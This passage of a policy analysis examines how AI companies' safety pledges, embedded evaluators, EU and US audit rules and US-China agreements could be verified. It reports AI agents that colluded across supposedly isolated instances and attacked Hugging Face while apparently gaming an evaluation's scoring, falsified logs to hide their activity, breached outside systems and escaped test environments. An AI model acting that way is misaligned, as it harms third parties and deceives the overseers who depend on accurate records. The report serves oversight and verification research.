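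The change also made the promise harder to check. An outsider with enough access could have tested the old pledge by examining Anthropic's safeguards. The new pledge also depends on how far competitors are behind Anthropic, which Anthropic can only estimate. Anthropic writes the risk reports that the policy relies on, and it can also change the policy.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI therefore decides when the pause ends, and the public evidence for both pauses is its own statements.

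To confirm the August pause, a rival would have needed a log of what OpenAI's chips did, set up before the pause began. Electricity use would not have been enough, because the company could have moved the idle chips to other work. If OpenAI had secretly continued the paused training on 5 per cent of its capacity, a verifier with a complete and tamper-proof log of the two weeks would have needed 59 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding out.

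*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement in which AI company employees asked for international pacing tools, is about this gap. It doesn't commit any company to slow down, so no company can breach it. But a promise to pause would be worth much more to a rival if such tools existed, and companies under pressure to compete have little reason to pay for them alone.

### Evaluators inside the companies

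Dario Amodei proposed a stronger kind of evidence in his essay of 12 September. Independent evaluators would work inside an AI company, with access like an employee's, and follow models through their training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same that day.

Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally. The danger may also depend on whether the company monitors all of its internal use, which testing the model alone does not reveal. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so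 it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work and that Anthropic will pay for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

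OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit organisation, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. It sets its own priorities within that run.
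- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for them, though it will also publish some.
- Transluce is the fourth.

OpenAI says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks the four are well chosen, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He adds that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. OpenAI's description supports him on the pledge, since "some" of what researchers use is less than an employee's access.

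Under these limits, METR can learn a great deal about the run it has been allowed to examine, but it cannot tell from that run whether OpenAI is secretly carrying out another. An evaluator with continuing access to the company's whole schedule of computing jobs could have confirmed the August pause.

Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
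2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

All four are about behaviour, not how much computation OpenAI uses. The third is especially hard to check because a single attempt would make it false, and random sampling would probably miss that attempt. Apollo would have to rely on monitors that search all the records, and then find out how often those monitors fail.

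Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

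That last right is valuable because it at least lets readers see where the evidence stops. But a rival company or a foreign government would still receive Apollo's judgement without the material behind it. Apollo is in effect a designated verifier that everyone else has to trust.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments in which an evaluator tries to verify or disprove a developer's claims, with public results. It warns that the exercise may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Six people working for four months provide two person-years of work, and the company has more than one frontier model to examine.

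Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. Whoever is right, interviews are of little use for verification if staff think an honest answer could get them fired. An agreement could help by stating which disclosures to evaluators are always permitted.

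### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Outside organisations had already investigated OpenAI once. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined what the agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. These findings are much more specific than a test of the finished model could provide, and METR could reach them only by studying records of the agents' activity.

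The findings about numbers are more secure than the finding about motive. A second investigator with the same records could repeat the count of messages. Any account of motive is an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did, and an AI model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced its actions, so METR's word "seemed" is appropriate.

It is harder to establish that the records are complete. An investigator who arrives after an incident can study what the company hands over, but cannot tell from those records alone whether others are missing. The investigator also cannot rule out similar behaviour in evaluations they have not examined. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word on both points unless they have another source. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, so even an honest company could hand over false records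 without knowing it.

A gateway like the one described earlier would have prevented both the agents and OpenAI from tampering with the record of traffic entering and leaving the cluster. Messages that stayed inside the cluster would have needed their own protected logs.

Hugging Face, the victim, provided the most independent evidence. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's account with what had happened on its own systems. Similarly, VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A secret training run, by contrast, damages no outside systems that a victim could investigate.

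METR is now also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into the systems of other organisations. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. This should give a fuller picture than transcripts alone, but it still depends on Anthropic to open its records and make its staff available.

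### Auditors by agreement and by law

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, under which companies would "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and has no legal penalty. CNBC notes that it left open who pays the auditors, how much access they get and to whom they report. An audit's value depends on these points. OpenAI's claim that its November agreements fulfil the accord is plausible, but the accord's terms are loose enough to be easy to meet.

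A public promise can still have some legal force. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, has opened an inquiry into the AI companies. But the commission would have to show that a statement was false or misleading, which is hard to do with a promise that specifies so little.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can require it to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

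This is the only commitment here that combines a right to look with a stated penalty for a breach. The American or Chinese government would learn what the Commission concluded but would have to take its word, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and could not simply pass on the evidence. A developer must tell the Commission when a model reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission has no chip logs with which to check the figure.

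Some American states are moving towards compulsory or officially recognised audits. Illinois has an audit requirement that starts in 2028. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would make it easier to exclude auditors with a record of bad work, and official designation would give a certificate more standing than one from a firm the developer hired on its own. Developers would still choose among the approved firms, though, and might prefer a lenient one.

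Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in an interview with The Indian Express. A Chinese safety framework also lists dangers such as models deceiving evaluators or escaping test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and no current rule gives independent evaluators an ongoing presence inside a Chinese laboratory.

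The Chinese rules apply when a company provides a service to the public, and the European rules apply mainly to models placed on the market, so both give regulators the least power over models that a company uses only internally. Apollo expects some of the worst risks to come from this internal use. Zhao adds that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service in China, and that the developer cannot easily withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. An embedded evaluator could follow a model from the start of training, but under the voluntary schemes the company can end the arrangement.

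### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry and the White House described the outcome in similar terms, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence". Neither account defined "incident". An investor quoted in the article asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

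Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. The Hugging Face attack shows why the domestic step matters. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find that its agents had probably been responsible, and until then the American government could not have had a report from the company to pass on.

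Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

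The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The statement was still a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win.

Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor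 compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to settle which actions count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

This rule would be very hard to check even if they did. An officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds is involved in the decision, and so is one who spends an hour examining the evidence. A video of the control room might not show whether the officer made a real decision or approved the recommendation as a formality, and no armed force is likely to let a rival watch.

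The incident channel is more practical, but it serves a different purpose from verification. A government reporting an incident chooses what to disclose, whereas verification lets a rival examine evidence that would expose a violation even if the government wanted to hide it. The channel could therefore work as intended while both countries exceeded all the proposed limits on training.

Silence on the channel is also hard to interpret. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of a serious incident in any three months, and reports 60 per cent of its incidents. After three months without a report, the chance that it has had an unreported incident is 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 9 per cent. If it reports only 10 per cent of incidents, the chance is about 18 per cent, barely below the original 20 per cent. The other government does not know the reporting rate, so it cannot tell which figure applies.

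Even a prompt report may not convince the other government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times cites, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A government that was attacking would also call the intrusion an accident. Logs that the other side could authenticate would make the assurance much stronger, so even an incident channel would benefit from verification tools.

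Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told The Straits Times that the two sides need only recognise shared vulnerabilities to set up a notification system, without first building strategic trust. With agreed contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures, they could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. This is a good case for building the channel, but it would reassure each side only if the other answered. According to the same article, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

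Regular use might also help the two governments agree on terms. They would have to decide what an AI agent is, when access counts as unauthorised and how to describe a model without revealing its design. A later agreement on limits would need many of the same definitions. But Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

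### The commitments compared

The table applies the four questions to the main commitments. None of these commitments lets rivals use their own tools to check compliance, and none covers undeclared chips.

| Commitment | What its maker claims | Evidence | Who may check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | It manages the risks of its models, but may not pause without a significant lead | Its own risk reports | Readers of the reports | No outside penalty |
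| OpenAI's pauses | It stopped specified work on its latest models | Its own statements | No outside checker announced | No outside penalty |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluator | Outsiders get access like an employee's | The evaluator's findings | Accenture, which Anthropic pays | Not settled |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Outsiders can test selected claims about its models | Selected models, data and records | Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce | Unfavourable findings may become public |
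| White House Accord | Companies work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Depends on each company's arrangement | The auditor a company selects | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Developers meet their legal duties | Documents, and access to the model on request | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Fines or withdrawal from the market |
| US-China incident channel | Each government will warn the other of serious incidents | The warning itself | The government that receives it, using its own intelligence | Not stated |
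| US-China understanding on military AI | Humans take part in major military decisions | None announced | No checker announced | Not stated |
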